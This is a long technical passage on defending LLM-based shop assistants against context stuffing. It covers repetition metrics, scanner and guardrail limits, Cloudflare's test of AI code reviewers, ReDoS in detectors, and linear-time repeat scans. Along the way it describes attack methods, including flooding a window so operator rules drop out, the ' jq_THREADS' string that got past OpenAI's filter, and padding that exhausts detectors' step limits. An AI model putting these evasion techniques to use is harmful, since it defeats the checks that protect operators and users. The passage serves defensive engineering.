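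AATMF's *Context Length Exploitation*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, suggests an alert when requests consistently fill more than 90 percent of the window, but gives no test results for that figure. In the earlier example of a shop with a 128,000-token window, software that drops the oldest items loses the refund limit once the customer has pasted just over 100,000 tokens. The alert would come at about 95,000 pasted tokens, only 12 pages earlier, and a customer who pasted everything in one message would reach both points at once. If the software kept only the last 20 messages, or compacted at 20,000 tokens, the limit could disappear while the window was mostly empty. It makes more sense to set the alert below the point where the shop's software starts to cut or summarise.

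AATMF also recommends tracking how fast a conversation grows. If a customer's messages have averaged 50 tokens and the next one has 40,000, the software can detect the jump regardless of how much space is left in the context window.

Size signals catch bulk text of any kind, including a dozen novels with no repetition. They also flag honest customers who upload a contract, a server log or a year of order records, so size alone is weak evidence of intent. They miss short floods, such as a five-token phrase repeated three thousand times, which at 15,000 tokens is smaller than many ordinary attachments.

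### Measuring repetition

Compression programs save space by storing repeated text only once, so they can also measure repetition. The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size.

If the customer's phrase has four words and 20 characters, including spaces, 3,000 copies make 60,000 characters. DEFLATE, the compression method behind zip and gzip files, stores the first copy, followed by instructions to go back 20 characters and copy the next 258, the most that one instruction can copy. It needs 233 instructions at about five bits each, or roughly 150 bytes. The first copy and the code tables bring the total to about 200 bytes.

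| | Ordinary English prose | Phrase repeated 3,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 60,000 characters | 60,000 characters |
| Compressed size | about 24,000 bytes | about 200 bytes |
| Compression ratio | about 2.5 | about 300 |
| Distinct four-word sequences | well over 90% | 4 of 11,997, or 0.03% |

The calculation takes a few milliseconds, and almost any threshold would separate these two texts. Real business data falls in between. Server logs repeat the same wording with different times, so ratios of 10 or more are common. Tables repeat column values, source code repeats indentation and licence notices, and contracts repeat whole clauses. The shop's order records, with the same field names in every entry, would look more like a log than a novel. A single threshold for all sources would therefore have to be very high to avoid flagging them.

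A compression ratio for the whole input can also hide a repeated passage. If the input contains the 60,000 characters of repeated text and 400 pages of ordinary prose, the overall ratio rises only from 2.5 to about 2.7. Measuring blocks of about 10,000 characters separately avoids this. DEFLATE also misses repeats more than 32,768 characters apart, so it treats a second copy of a long book chapter as new text.

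The share of distinct word sequences, in the last row of the table, doesn't have that limit. The software takes every run of four consecutive words in the text and divides the number of distinct runs by the total. This needs more memory than compression, and it doesn't work on text without spaces, such as a long row of one letter. Legal boilerplate also lowers the share, but rarely close to 0.03 percent.

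Dropbox's suggestion of analysing character frequencies covers the row of letters. The usual measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed per character:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of the text that one character makes up. English prose scores a little over 4 bits, two alternating characters score 1 bit, and a single repeated character scores 0. Lines of dashes and tables full of zeros also score low. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of the characters, so three thousand copies of an ordinary sentence score the same as one copy and can pass as ordinary text.

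Unlike these measures, an exact search for repeated strings shows which string repeats and how many times. It also runs in linear time.

### What open-source scanners look for

ZugaShield, an open-source security tool for AI agents, has a function to detect context flooding in its *Prompt Armor* code. The function flags any text that is longer than 32,000 characters (about 20 pages), uses any one word more than 100 times, or contains the same 100-character block more than ten times. ZugaShield quarantines text that meets any of these criteria.

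The word count includes common words. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty of English prose, so the function can flag an ordinary text of about 2,000 words, or seven pages. The function also discards carriage returns, because it splits the text at spaces and line breaks before counting. It would not have detected the 350 carriage returns that, placed between two short questions, made GPT-3.5 skip the first.

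The block count depends partly on luck, because the function samples a block only every 50 characters. A repeated paragraph of exactly 1,000 characters triggers it after eleven copies. A paragraph of 1,001 characters would need about 500 copies, because the function samples the same block only once in every 50. The size limit would flag such a text much sooner, unless an operator has raised it to allow long documents.

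ZugaShield assigns these hits a confidence of 80 or 85 percent, but those figures are constants in the code, not measured rates. Its flooding check runs seventh of ten, after several sets of regular expressions, so an enormous input goes through all of those before ZugaShield measures its length. Some regexes become extremely slow on long, repetitive text, so it is better to measure length first.

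PromptShield, another open-source scanner, uses no AI model, and all its detectors run in linear time. According to PromptShield's *Scanning Pipeline*, it reports problems without changing the text and can stop at the first one. The document describes no check for repetition and gives no accuracy figures. The sample code in *Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection* checks for only one form of repetition, five or more newlines in a row, which a large gap in an email would also match. The guide recommends measuring detection and false-alarm rates but reports none. None of these three sources computes a compression ratio.

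### Why guardrail models are weak detectors

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes a small classifier that labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Filler text doesn't do this, so by that definition "benign" is the correct label.

Guardrails also accept far less text than the models they protect. Prompt Guard 2 takes 512 tokens at a time, and Meta advises developers to split longer inputs and scan the parts in parallel. The example code in ProtectAI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* cuts the text off at 512 tokens. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* gives a limit of 10,000 characters for Prompt Shields, and Google Cloud limits the injection filter in Model Armor to 65,536 tokens.

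| Guardrail | Most text in one check | In pages, roughly | What happens to longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 512 tokens | 1 | The developer has to split it |
| ProtectAI's classifier, example code | 512 tokens | 1 | The code drops the rest |
| Prompt Shields | 10,000 characters | 6 | The service returns an error |
| Model Armor, injection filter | 65,536 tokens | 160 | If the filter finds no match, it reports that it skipped detection |

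Astra, by comparison, accepts about 2,300 pages. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, which is older preview documentation, describes the Prompt Shields error, which may have changed since.

An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* gave a limit of 2,000 tokens, beyond which the filter became less accurate without returning an error. Google Cloud later raised the limit to 10,000 and began to report skipped checks. The shop's software has to treat "skipped" as "not checked", because code that only tests whether the filter found a match would let the text through. Model Armor also checks each prompt without the conversation history, according to Google Cloud, so it can't detect a conversation that fills up gradually.

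Comparing the amount of text the classifier checked with the amount sent shows how much went unchecked. Amazon's Bedrock service returns both numbers, in characters, according to AWS's *GuardrailTextCharactersCoverage*. AATMF suggests flagging a request when more than 20 percent of the context goes unchecked. That threshold seems too high for a large window, since a fifth of a million tokens is about 500 pages.

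Splitting long text lets a filter check all of it, but adds calls and delay. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway that divides text into parts of up to 10,000 characters and sends each to Microsoft's service. By default, the gateway blocks the request if a check fails or times out. The shop's 400 pages of order records would need 64 calls. Prompt Guard 2 would need to scan the same records in 313 segments, which would take 29 seconds one after another at Meta's figure of 92 milliseconds per segment.

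False alarms accumulate too. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless segments, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 96 percent of harmless documents with 313 segments. In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested injection detectors on long papers, résumés, emails and code, and found that smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms. Most detectors flagged nearly everything or missed nearly everything. Prompt Guard 2 caught at least 95 percent of the attacks in the synthetic documents but also flagged between 41 and 95 percent of the harmless ones, depending on the type of document.

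In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), a test of fifteen detectors, the same classifier flagged at most 0.6 percent of harmless outputs from agents' tools, so its performance depends on what it reads. False-alarm rates across the fifteen ranged from zero to more than 90 percent. One detector flagged a message that only confirmed a password change. Removing the field names from records cut that detector's false alarms from 20 percent to under 7, which suggests that structured data such as order records can set off a guardrail model as well as a repetition check.

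Both studies measured hidden commands, not stuffing. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 catches 97.5 percent of English jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and ProtectAI reports an accuracy of 94.8 percent for its own detector. Neither company breaks its results down by input length, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors catch stuffing either.

### Cloudflare's test of AI reviewers

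A large general-purpose model can check much more text than a small classifier, but truncation and dilution affect it as they affect the assistant it protects. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts small programs on its network, had seven such models review 100 programs it had already confirmed as malicious or abusive. The table shows how often the models recognised the programs in their original form.

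| File size | Programs | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% |
| 100 to 500 KB | 18 | 100% |
| 500 KB to 1 MB | 3 | 71% |
| 1 to 3 MB | 10 | 70% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% |

When Cloudflare added 20 comments falsely describing each program as safe, detection in the largest files fell to 12 percent, but file size affected detection far more than the comments did.

Cloudflare blames both truncation and dilution, but the result for the largest files doesn't distinguish between their effects. The models' windows held between 376 KB and 2.8 MB, so every model received only part of any file over 3 MB. An operator who sees a "benign" verdict on such a file first needs to know how much of it the model received.

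The study also offers some evidence that heavy repetition gives an attacker away. With 1,000 misleading comments per program, five of the seven models flagged more programs than before, and two flagged fewer. Cloudflare reports a 99 percent detection rate for files that were more than half comments. But most of those files were probably small, and the models caught nearly all small files even when they had no comments. The test also included no harmless programs, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent.

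With that many comments, some models returned garbled text or refused to answer. Software that blocks a program only when the model answers "malicious" would let those programs through, so an unreadable verdict should count as a failed check. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the review and, if a file has to be shortened, keeping the code that determines what the program does rather than standard library code.

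### Checking the finished prompt

The most direct check is for the software to search the assembled prompt, just before each call to the model, for the exact wording of every rule that applies. This takes about as long as searching a document for a few phrases. It detects a missing rule, such as a refund limit, whether a flood of text, a poor summary or a programming mistake removed it.

The search for the operator's instructions has to cover only the operator's part of the prompt, because a customer who quotes the refund policy puts the same words into the conversation. It also has to run after the last step that can shorten the prompt. If the AI company's server does the cutting, the shop's own copy still looks complete. Many services report how many input tokens they processed, and a number well below the shop's own count means the prompt was cut. That number arrives only with the reply,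 so the software has to compare the two before it pays a refund.

False alarms come from harmless changes to a rule's text, such as a different line break or an update that the checker hasn't received. Compaction causes more of them, because a summary may state the rule correctly in other words. Pinned rules avoid this problem. For a rule that survives only in a summary, a second model would have to judge whether it is still there, as in Chen's experiment. This requires an extra call, and the second model can be wrong.

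This check can't detect dilution or the effects of repeated text, but it is the only signal that shows the loss directly. The scanners described above don't include it because they examine incoming text. The nearest published advice is AATMF's recommendation never to truncate the system prompt.

### The order of the checks, and what to do on a hit

The size check runs first because it takes the least compute and limits how much text the later checks have to process. The rule check also takes little compute, but it can't run until the prompt exists.

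| Order | Check | Response to a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokens from each source | Ask the user for a smaller file; shorten web pages and tool results |
| 2 | Repetition, block by block | Replace the run with one copy and a count |
| 3 | Guardrail model, over the whole text | Isolate the text or pass it to a person |
| 4 | Every rule present | Don't send; rebuild the prompt, and refuse if a rule is still missing |

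*Input Detection Strategies for Prompt Injection* also recommends running checks that need little compute before those that need more. It suggests stricter thresholds for sensitive applications, which would include an assistant that can pay out money.

Rejecting text is the simplest response, but a false alarm then blocks legitimate work. In Liu's test, one of ProtectAI's classifiers flagged 30 percent of harmless tool outputs. Because most tasks involve several outputs, rejecting the flagged ones would have stopped 69 percent of the tasks. An unusual size or a high compression ratio is rarely enough evidence to justify rejecting text.

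Shortening works well for repeated text. If a log contains the same error message three thousand times, one copy and a note of the count give the model nearly all the same information. The software should shorten the untrusted text before it assembles the prompt, so that it can't remove any of the rules by mistake.

Isolation suits long material that the assistant needs. A separate model call, with no access to the refund tool, can read the 400 pages of order records and return only the order number, the date and the amount. The assistant that can issue refunds then never receives the full records. The extracted fields are still untrusted, so the software should check their format and limit their length.

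Google Cloud recommends starting with a mode that records hits without blocking anything, then adjusting the thresholds. This is sensible for the size and repetition checks, because the shop needs to know how its own logs, tables and contracts score before it can set limits. The rule check can block from the first day if the shop has pinned its rules, because a prompt without the refund limit is wrong regardless of the cause.

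## Why can a regular expression that looks for repetition bring a service down?

A regular expression, or regex, describes a text pattern in compact notation, and a program called a matching engine searches text for that pattern. A few characters can describe any string that repeats, so a regex is a natural first choice for a repetition check. But on a long text without repetition, this search can keep a processor busy for minutes or hours, and customers whose requests are waiting behind it get no answer.

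An input can make a regex run so long that the service stalls, which security researchers call regular-expression denial of service (ReDoS). Davis, Servant and Lee name three conditions for it in *Using Selective Memoization to Defeat Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)*: the engine uses backtracking, the pattern is slow on some inputs, and outsiders can get their text to the regex. A stuffing detector always meets the last condition because its purpose is to read text from outsiders.

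### How backtracking multiplies the work

The standard regular expression engines in Python, Java, JavaScript and most other popular languages use backtracking. They try one way to fit the pattern to the text, and if that fails, they return to the last choice and try the next option.

The textbook example of a slow pattern is `^(a+)+$`. The symbols `^` and `$` stand for the start and end of the text, `a+` for one or more a's, and the outer plus sign for one or more groups of them. The pattern matches any text made up only of a's. If the text is 30 a's, the engine puts them all into one group and finds a match immediately.

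If a b is added at the end, no match is possible, but the engine fails only after trying every way to divide the a's into groups. There are 29 gaps between 30 letters, and each gap may or may not separate two groups, which gives 2²⁹ divisions, or about 537 million. The engine also tries groupings that cover only part of the run, which brings the total to about 1.1 billion. At 100 million attempts a second, that takes 11 seconds. Each additional a doubles the time, so 40 a's would take about three hours.

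Other patterns grow more slowly and still cause trouble. `\s+$` finds whitespace at the end of a text, for example to trim it. Suppose the text contains 20,000 spaces in a row with a word after them. The engine starts at the first space, reads all 20,000, finds a letter where the text should end, and fails. It then starts again at the second space and reads 19,999, and so on:

20,000 + 19,999 + … + 1 ≈ 200 million checks

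The matching time is quadratic, so twice as many spaces take four times as long. A flood of carriage returns, like the one that made GPT-3.5 skip a question, would slow this pattern just as much, because `\s` matches them too.

### Two outages without an attacker

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, went down for 34 minutes in July 2016 because of a slightly longer version of `\s+$`. ADTmag's *Malformed Stack Overflow Post Chokes Regex, Crashes Site* (2016) reproduces the technical part of the company's post-mortem. A question on the site contained about 20,000 whitespace characters in the middle of a line. It appeared on the home page, so every visit to the home page ran the regex on it. The load balancer, which distributes visitors among the servers, also used the home page to check whether servers were healthy, so it took the slow ones out of service and the whole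 site became unavailable. Stack Overflow replaced the regex with an ordinary text function.

The second outage came from a security filter. On July 2, 2019, Cloudflare added a rule to the firewall it runs for its customers' websites. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how a regex in that rule, meant to detect malicious scripts, used up the processors that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's network worldwide. According to Cloudflare, traffic fell by as much as 82 percent. It recovered after 27 minutes, once engineers had switched off the whole firewall. They had trouble reaching the switch because their internal tools relied on the same network.

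The critical part of that regex was equivalent to `.*.*=.*`, which means anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match the three characters "x=x" and 555 when 20 x's follow the equals sign. If the text is just 20 x's, with no equals sign, the engine takes 4,067 steps to find no match, so a failed match takes far more work than a successful one, as it did with the a's and the spaces.

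Several safeguards failed at Cloudflare. A limit on processor use would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake some weeks earlier, in a change meant to make the firewall use less processing power. The tests checked whether rules caught the right requests, but not how long they took. The new rule was in a trial mode that records matches without blocking anything, which didn't help because the engine still has to run a regex to find out whether it matches. The same would apply to a shop that followed Google Cloud's advice and started its stuffing checks in a record-only mode.

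### A pattern for repeated text

A developer who wants to find repetition might write `(.{10,}?)\1{4,}`. The dot matches any character except a line break, and `{10,}` requires at least ten of them. The question mark makes the engine try the shortest match first. The parentheses store the matched text, and the backreference `\1` matches only another copy of it. The `{4,}` requires at least four more copies in a row. The pattern therefore finds any unit of ten or more characters that occurs at least five times in a row, even if the developer doesn't know the unit in advance.

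The engine stores characters 1 to 10 and compares them with the next ten. In ordinary prose they differ, usually at the first character. The engine then tries characters 1 to 11, then 1 to 12, and so on until the stored unit reaches the end of the line. After that, it moves to the second character and starts again with a unit of ten. A unit longer than a fifth of the remaining text can't fit five times, but engines don't normally skip such units, and skipping them would still leave a fifth of the attempts.

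For a line of n characters without repeats, the number of attempts is:

(n − 9)(n − 8) / 2 ≈ n² / 2

One unbroken line of 100,000 characters therefore takes about 5 billion attempts. The next table assumes 100 million attempts a second.

| Text without repeats, in one line | Characters | Attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pages | 10,000 | 50 million | half a second |
| 60 pages | 100,000 | 5 billion | 50 seconds |
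| 400 pages of order records | 640,000 | 205 billion | 34 minutes |
| Astra's full input, about 2,300 pages | 3.7 million | 6.8 trillion | 19 hours |

If the same 100,000 characters are split into lines of 80, the engine needs only about 3 million attempts, because the dot stops at the end of each line. But the pattern then misses a phrase that an attacker has pasted once per line. To catch it, the developer has to turn on the option that lets the dot match line breaks, and the engine then treats the whole text as one line. Data from other programs often arrives without line breaks anyway, and attackers can leave them out.

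An honest customer's contract can delay a regular expression that looks for repetition, because the engine does the most work when it finds none. With `^(a+)+$`, an attacker has to supply unusual text to cause a delay. A stuffing detector also receives the longest inputs by design, so its worst case is routine. Even a text that does contain a flood can be slow to search. If 60 pages of varied text come first, the engine tries every unit length from every position in those pages before it reaches the repeated phrase.

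Software that checks regexes for ReDoS may not warn the developer about a vulnerable one. Mahassadi, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools*, ran five such tools on thousands of regexes and found that the tools often disagreed about which ones were vulnerable. Liu, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences*, point out that tools which analyse a pattern's structure can miss vulnerabilities caused by backreferences, because they are designed as if every step takes the same short time, whereas a backreference may have to compare thousands of characters.

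Their example is `(a*)\1b`, which matches some a's, the same number again, and a b. On a text of n a's with no b, the group takes all of them, then gives them back one at a time. Once it holds half or fewer, a full second copy fits, so the engine compares the two copies character by character before failing to find a b. These comparisons total about n²/8 character checks, or 50 million for 20,000 a's. The existing tools would classify this pattern as safe. Liu and colleagues then examined 278 rules with backreferences from Snort, a program that inspects network traffic for attacks. They found 45 that were vulnerable because of their backreferences, including 15 that a conventional check of the pattern's structure would miss.

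### Why a safer engine does not solve it

After the outage, Cloudflare decided to move to RE2 or Rust's regex engine, both of which guarantee linear time. They use a method that Ken Thompson published in 1968. The engine reads the text once and keeps a list of all the places in the pattern it could have reached, rather than following one possibility at a time. When it matches `^(a+)+$` against 30 a's and a b, the millions of ways to group the letters all lead to the same few places in the pattern, so the engine merges them and finishes after 31 characters.

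Backreferences prevent this merging. Suppose one possibility has stored ten characters and another has stored eleven, and both have reached `\1`. Each must match different text next, so the engine has to track them separately. On a long text, the list could grow to millions of entries. RE2 and the engines of Go and Rust therefore leave backreferences out and return an error for the repetition pattern. Other engines accept backreferences but give up the guarantee. *Towards an Effective Method of ReDoS Detection for Non-backtracking Engines* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the search program grep normally avoids backtracking but uses it for these patterns.

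No improvement to Thompson's method would let it detect this kind of repetition, because the method recognises only regular languages. A set of texts is a regular language if a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise it while reading each text once. The set of texts that consist of a string followed by itself is not a regular language, and neither is the set that a repetition detector has to recognise.

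To see why, suppose a machine with a million states could detect repetition, and it reads a text of more than a million characters without any repeats. The machine must be in the same state at two different points in the text, because it has fewer states than the text has characters. If we insert 50 extra copies of the stretch between those two points, each copy returns the machine to that state, so it still reports no repetition, although the text now contains the same stretch more than 50 times in a row.

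Matching with backreferences is also NP-complete in general, a result that Liu and colleagues credit to Alfred Aho. No known method solves NP-complete problems reasonably fast on every input, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This is why no engine promises linear time for every pattern with backreferences. But the proof depends on allowing patterns to contain any number of stored groups. The repetition pattern has only one, and a program written only to find repeats can do so in linear time.

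If the operator already knows the phrase, a regex can look for many copies of it without a backreference. Such a pattern describes a regular language, so RE2 can search for it. But attackers can easily change their phrase, and large repetition counts can slow down engines like RE2 too. *Counting in Regexes Considered Harmful* (Turoňová, Holík and colleagues) calls such counts the "known Achilles heel" of engines that don't backtrack.

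The pattern `.*a.{300}`, which looks for an a followed by 300 characters, shows the problem. Any a in the last 300 characters might be the right one, so the engine has to track the positions of them all. There are 2³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. RE2 constructs a new state for each arrangement it hasn't seen before, which happens at almost every character if the text is varied enough. Su and colleagues got RE2 to spend more than six seconds on this pattern with a 100-kilobyte text, the same size as the 60-page example above. They also found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities of this general kind in 85 software projects. A linear-time engine is still much safer than a backtracking one, but it only guarantees how the running time grows with the text, and a large count in the pattern can multiply that time.

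### ReDoS in language-model software

Several advisories from 2025 and 2026 concern the software around language models. One of these, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), describes a guardrail filter in OpenShift AI that let callers supply their own regexes and ran them in Python's backtracking engine, with no limit on running time or text length. One request with a pattern much like `^(a+)+$` could occupy a worker process indefinitely. The standard setup had four workers, so four requests could stop the whole filter.

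Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10, partly because end users don't normally reach this filter directly. The attacker also had to supply the pattern. In a stuffing detector, the developer has already written a slow pattern, so an attacker only needs to supply the text.

OpenCVE's *Redos (Regular Expression Denial of Service) at Code Extraction Block in significant-gravitas/autogpt* (2026) reports that a long sequence of spaces alone could stall a code-extraction component in AutoGPT, an open-source platform for building agents. Each of the component's two regexes contained two neighbouring elements that could both match a space, so the engine tried every way to divide the spaces between them. Version 0.6.32 fixed this. The advisory covers only the attack on the regex, but the same input would also be a simple form of context stuffing.

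vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a company's own servers, had a similar flaw in the code that recognises when a model is calling a tool. The US government's vulnerability database, in NVD's *CVE-2025-48887 Detail*, lists versions from 0.6.4 up to but not including 0.9.0 as affected. OSV's *vllm* (2026) adds further slow regexes in other parts of vLLM, including the code that receives chat requests.

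CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-emergency centre, lists two more cases in its database. In one, Anthropic's TypeScript toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, generated a regex with one repetition inside another. In the other, versions of the agent OpenClaw before 2026.2.19 built a regex from the details of users mentioned in a chat message without neutralising special characters. According to CIRCL, an attacker could use this to block messages or to remove other text before it reached the model.

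These advisories show that developers of language-model software make the same mistakes with regexes as other developers, and that the affected code often handles text from strangers, though none of the advisories involves a detector for repeated text. It is less clear how often attackers exploit such flaws. Mahassadi and colleagues counted 490 published ReDoS vulnerabilities in all kinds of software, with about 60 new ones a year since a peak of 103 in 2020. Of 286 from 2019 to 2023, 277 were on a list of exploited vulnerabilities that the group had compiled earlier, mostly from security companies' data. But none of the 490 is in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

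### Limiting the work

An operator who wants to keep the repetition pattern could split the text into blocks of 10,000 characters, about six pages each, and search each block in half a second. Unlike a limit on the total length, this would still let the detector check long inputs, which is its purpose. A flood of a short phrase would fill whole blocks, so the search would miss little of it. The shop's 400 pages of order records would take 64 blocks and about 32 seconds, down from 34 minutes but still too slow for a chat.

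Limiting the length of the repeated unit is the most useful change a developer can make without abandoning the regex. With `(.{10,200}?)\1{4,}`, the engine tries at most 191 unit lengths from each position, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the text. The order records would take about 122 million attempts, or a little over a second. But an attacker who repeats a paragraph of 201 characters gets past this limit, and raising it to 2,000 characters makes the search about ten times slower. Each comparison also takes longer when the text almost repeats.

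Developers often fix slow regexes with possessive quantifiers, which stop the engine from giving back characters it has matched. `^(a++)+$` fails on the 30 a's and the b after a single attempt. The same change would not have prevented the Stack Overflow outage, because with `\s++$` the engine still starts again at each of the 20,000 spaces. In the repetition pattern, a possessive group would match the whole text and leave nothing for the backreference, so the detector would never find anything. Trying short matches first, as the repetition pattern already does, doesn't remove the problem either. It cut Graham-Cumming's example from 555 steps to 11, but a version with a semicolon at the end still took 5,353.

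Davis and colleagues propose changing the engine instead. With memoisation, a backtracking engine records each combination of a place in the pattern and a position in the text that has already failed, and never tries it again. For `^(a+)+$` and 30 a's, there are only around a hundred such combinations, so the engine avoids the billion attempts. A complete record would take too much memory for large patterns and long texts, so they store only the combinations they need and compress the record. For 90 percent of the slow regexes they tested, the memory needed no longer grew with the length of the text.

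Recording past failures doesn't guarantee linear time for patterns with backreferences, however. Whether `\1` matches depends on the text the group has stored as well as the position, so the record has to include both. In the repetition search, each of the 5 billion attempts stores a different stretch of text, so no attempt repeats an earlier one and the record saves no work.

Ruby has used memoisation since version 3.2, but it doesn't apply the technique to patterns with backreferences, so Mahassadi and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it makes ReDoS attacks impossible. *SoK* (2024), a survey of ReDoS research and regex engines, found that four major engines had added defences, but that these don't always reduce matching time to linear.

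### What happens after a timeout

The remaining protection is to stop the search after a set time or number of steps. Microsoft's .NET has a time limit for regexes, and PHP and Perl limit the number of steps. Python's built-in engine has neither, so a Python developer has to run the search in a separate process and stop it from outside. Davis and colleagues call choosing the limit a "Goldilocks" problem, because a tight limit rejects valid input and a loose one still lets an attacker waste a lot of processing time.

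No time limit works well for the repetition pattern. At the speed assumed above, one second is enough to check about 14,000 characters, or nine pages, so any longer text without repeats or line breaks would reach the limit.

The software then has to either block or allow a text it hasn't finished checking. If it allows the text, an attacker can disable the detector by putting enough varied text before the flood. Liu and colleagues bypassed Snort this way, because its regex library stops after a set number of steps. The first part of their network packet used up the steps, so Snort skipped the rule and let the malicious second part through unexamined. Red Hat's advisory describes the same choice for its guardrail, where a stalled filter either stops the whole application or gives users unfiltered access to the model, depending on a setting.

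If the software blocks every text that times out, attackers gain nothing from the delay, but the shop would reject most long contracts and order records from honest customers. A timeout is hardly evidence of stuffing, because ordinary text uses up the full second, while a phrase repeated from the first character onwards matches almost at once.

An operator can avoid this choice by running a different check when the regex times out, such as measuring the compression ratio, which takes milliseconds even on long texts. But if that check is good enough to decide the cases the regex can't finish, it could run first on every text. A linear-time scan could then do the exact search the regex was meant for.

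## How does a linear-time scan find repeated text, and what does it miss?

The scan compares each character or token with the one a fixed distance earlier and counts how many match in a row. Its running time grows only linearly with the length of the text, so an attacker can't stall it as they can a regex. But it finds only exact copies of a string repeated back to back, so it misses a flood of varied text.

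### Counting matches

The simplest scan finds runs of a single symbol, either a character or a token. It reads the text once and keeps a counter, which goes up by one when a symbol matches the one before it and resets to one otherwise. The counter would reach 350 on the 350 carriage returns that made GPT-3.5 skip a question.

This misses repeated units that contain two or more different symbols. To find a unit of length p, the program has to compare each symbol with the one p places earlier. In abcabcabc, every letter from the fourth onwards equals the letter three places before it, which gives six matches in a row. The first copy has no earlier copy to match, so k copies of a unit of length p produce (k − 1) × p matches. Conversely, that many matches in a row mean there are k copies, because each copy equals the one before it.

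The developer doesn't know p in advance, so the program tries every length up to a limit P. In this pseudocode, n is the length of the text:

```
for p from 1 to P:
    matches = 0
    for i from p + 1 to n:
        if text[i] = text[i - p]:
            matches = matches + 1
            if matches = (k - 1) * p:
                report k copies of a unit of length p, ending at i
        else:
            matches = 0
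```

The program makes fewer than n comparisons for each p, so the total is below n × P. For 100,000 characters and P = 64, that is at most 6.4 million comparisons. At 100 million comparisons a second, the speed assumed for the regex, the scan takes about 0.06 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for the regex. For a fixed P, doubling the length of the text doubles the scan time.

vLLM, the program for running models on a company's own servers, includes a similar check for a different purpose. It can stop a model that has got stuck repeating itself, like the one that answered a request for 300 b's with almost 80,000 characters. The developer sets the shortest and longest unit to look for and the number of copies, which must be at least two. By default, vLLM leaves the check off.

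This code wouldn't work unchanged as a stuffing detector, because it looks only at the end of the text. If a customer pastes a phrase three thousand times and then asks for a refund, the text ends with the request, so the code misses the repetition.

### The string that passed OpenAI's first filter

The two-token string that Dropbox's team got past OpenAI's filter in January 2024 was " jq_THREADS", with a space in front. According to Breitenbach and Wood, the tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned it into the tokens 45748 and 57339. The team repeated it 2,048 times, which makes 4,096 tokens. The scan would give these results:

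| Distance p | Matches in a row | What the scan finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 2 | 4,094 | 2,048 copies of a two-token unit |
| 3 | 0 | Nothing |
| 4 | 4,092 | 1,024 copies of a four-token unit |

At a distance of 1 or 3, the program always compares two different tokens, so it finds no matches. OpenAI's first filter checked only a distance of 1.

The scan also finds matches at a distance of 4, because two copies of a two-token unit make a four-token unit. It should report only the shortest unit, to avoid counting the same flood several times. The shortest unit accounts for the others because of a result in *Fast Pattern Matching in Strings*, by Knuth, Morris and Pratt. If a text repeats with two unit lengths and is at least as long as both together, it also repeats with their greatest common divisor. For example, a long run that matches at distances of 4 and 6 must also match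 at 2.

### Units longer than the limit

With a limit of 64 tokens, the scan misses a 65-token paragraph, however often an attacker repeats it. The operator can raise the limit, P, but the running time grows in proportion. With P at 1,000, scanning the 100,000-character text takes one second.

The method that Knuth and colleagues describe has no such limit. For each position in the text, the program records the length of the longest string that both begins the text and ends at that position, not counting the entire text so far. For ababab, an example in Nayuki's *Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching*, the values are 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The final 4 means that the first four letters are the same as the last four. The text therefore matches itself when shifted by two places, so its shortest unit has two letters. In general:

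length of the shortest unit = length of the text − last value

If the result is more than half the length of the text, the unit doesn't occur twice in full, so the text as a whole isn't a repetition.

The program calculates each value from the earlier ones. If the next character continues the current match, the value goes up by one. If it doesn't, the program falls back to a shorter match and tries again. The value can rise by only one per character and can't go below zero, so the program can't fall back more times than the value has risen. This keeps the total to about two comparisons per character, or 200,000 for a text of 100,000 characters.

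However, the formula finds a repetition only if the repetition covers the whole text from the first character. If an attacker puts an x in front of ababab, all the values are zero. A greeting before the flood would hide it in the same way. The method is more useful when the software already divides its input into pieces, such as the fields of a form, and can check each one separately.

Main and Lorentz published an algorithm in 1982 that finds adjacent repeats anywhere in a text. As cp-algorithms' *Finding repetitions* explains, the algorithm splits the text in half, searches each half the same way, and then looks for repeats that cross the middle. For each possible unit length, it compares the text around a character next to the middle with the text around the character that many places away, and counts how many characters match in each direction. If the two counts add up to at least the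 unit length, there is a repeat. The algorithm builds tables in advance so that it can find each count in one step. For a text of n characters, the total work is proportional to n log n, or about 1.7 million steps for 100,000 characters, times a constant.

A developer who copied the sample code from that page could still create a service that attackers can stall, because the code lists every pair of identical neighbouring strings separately. Its worst input would be the kind of flood the detector is supposed to find. In a row of 100,000 identical letters, every stretch of even length is such a pair, so the list would have 2.5 billion entries and take up about 20 gigabytes.

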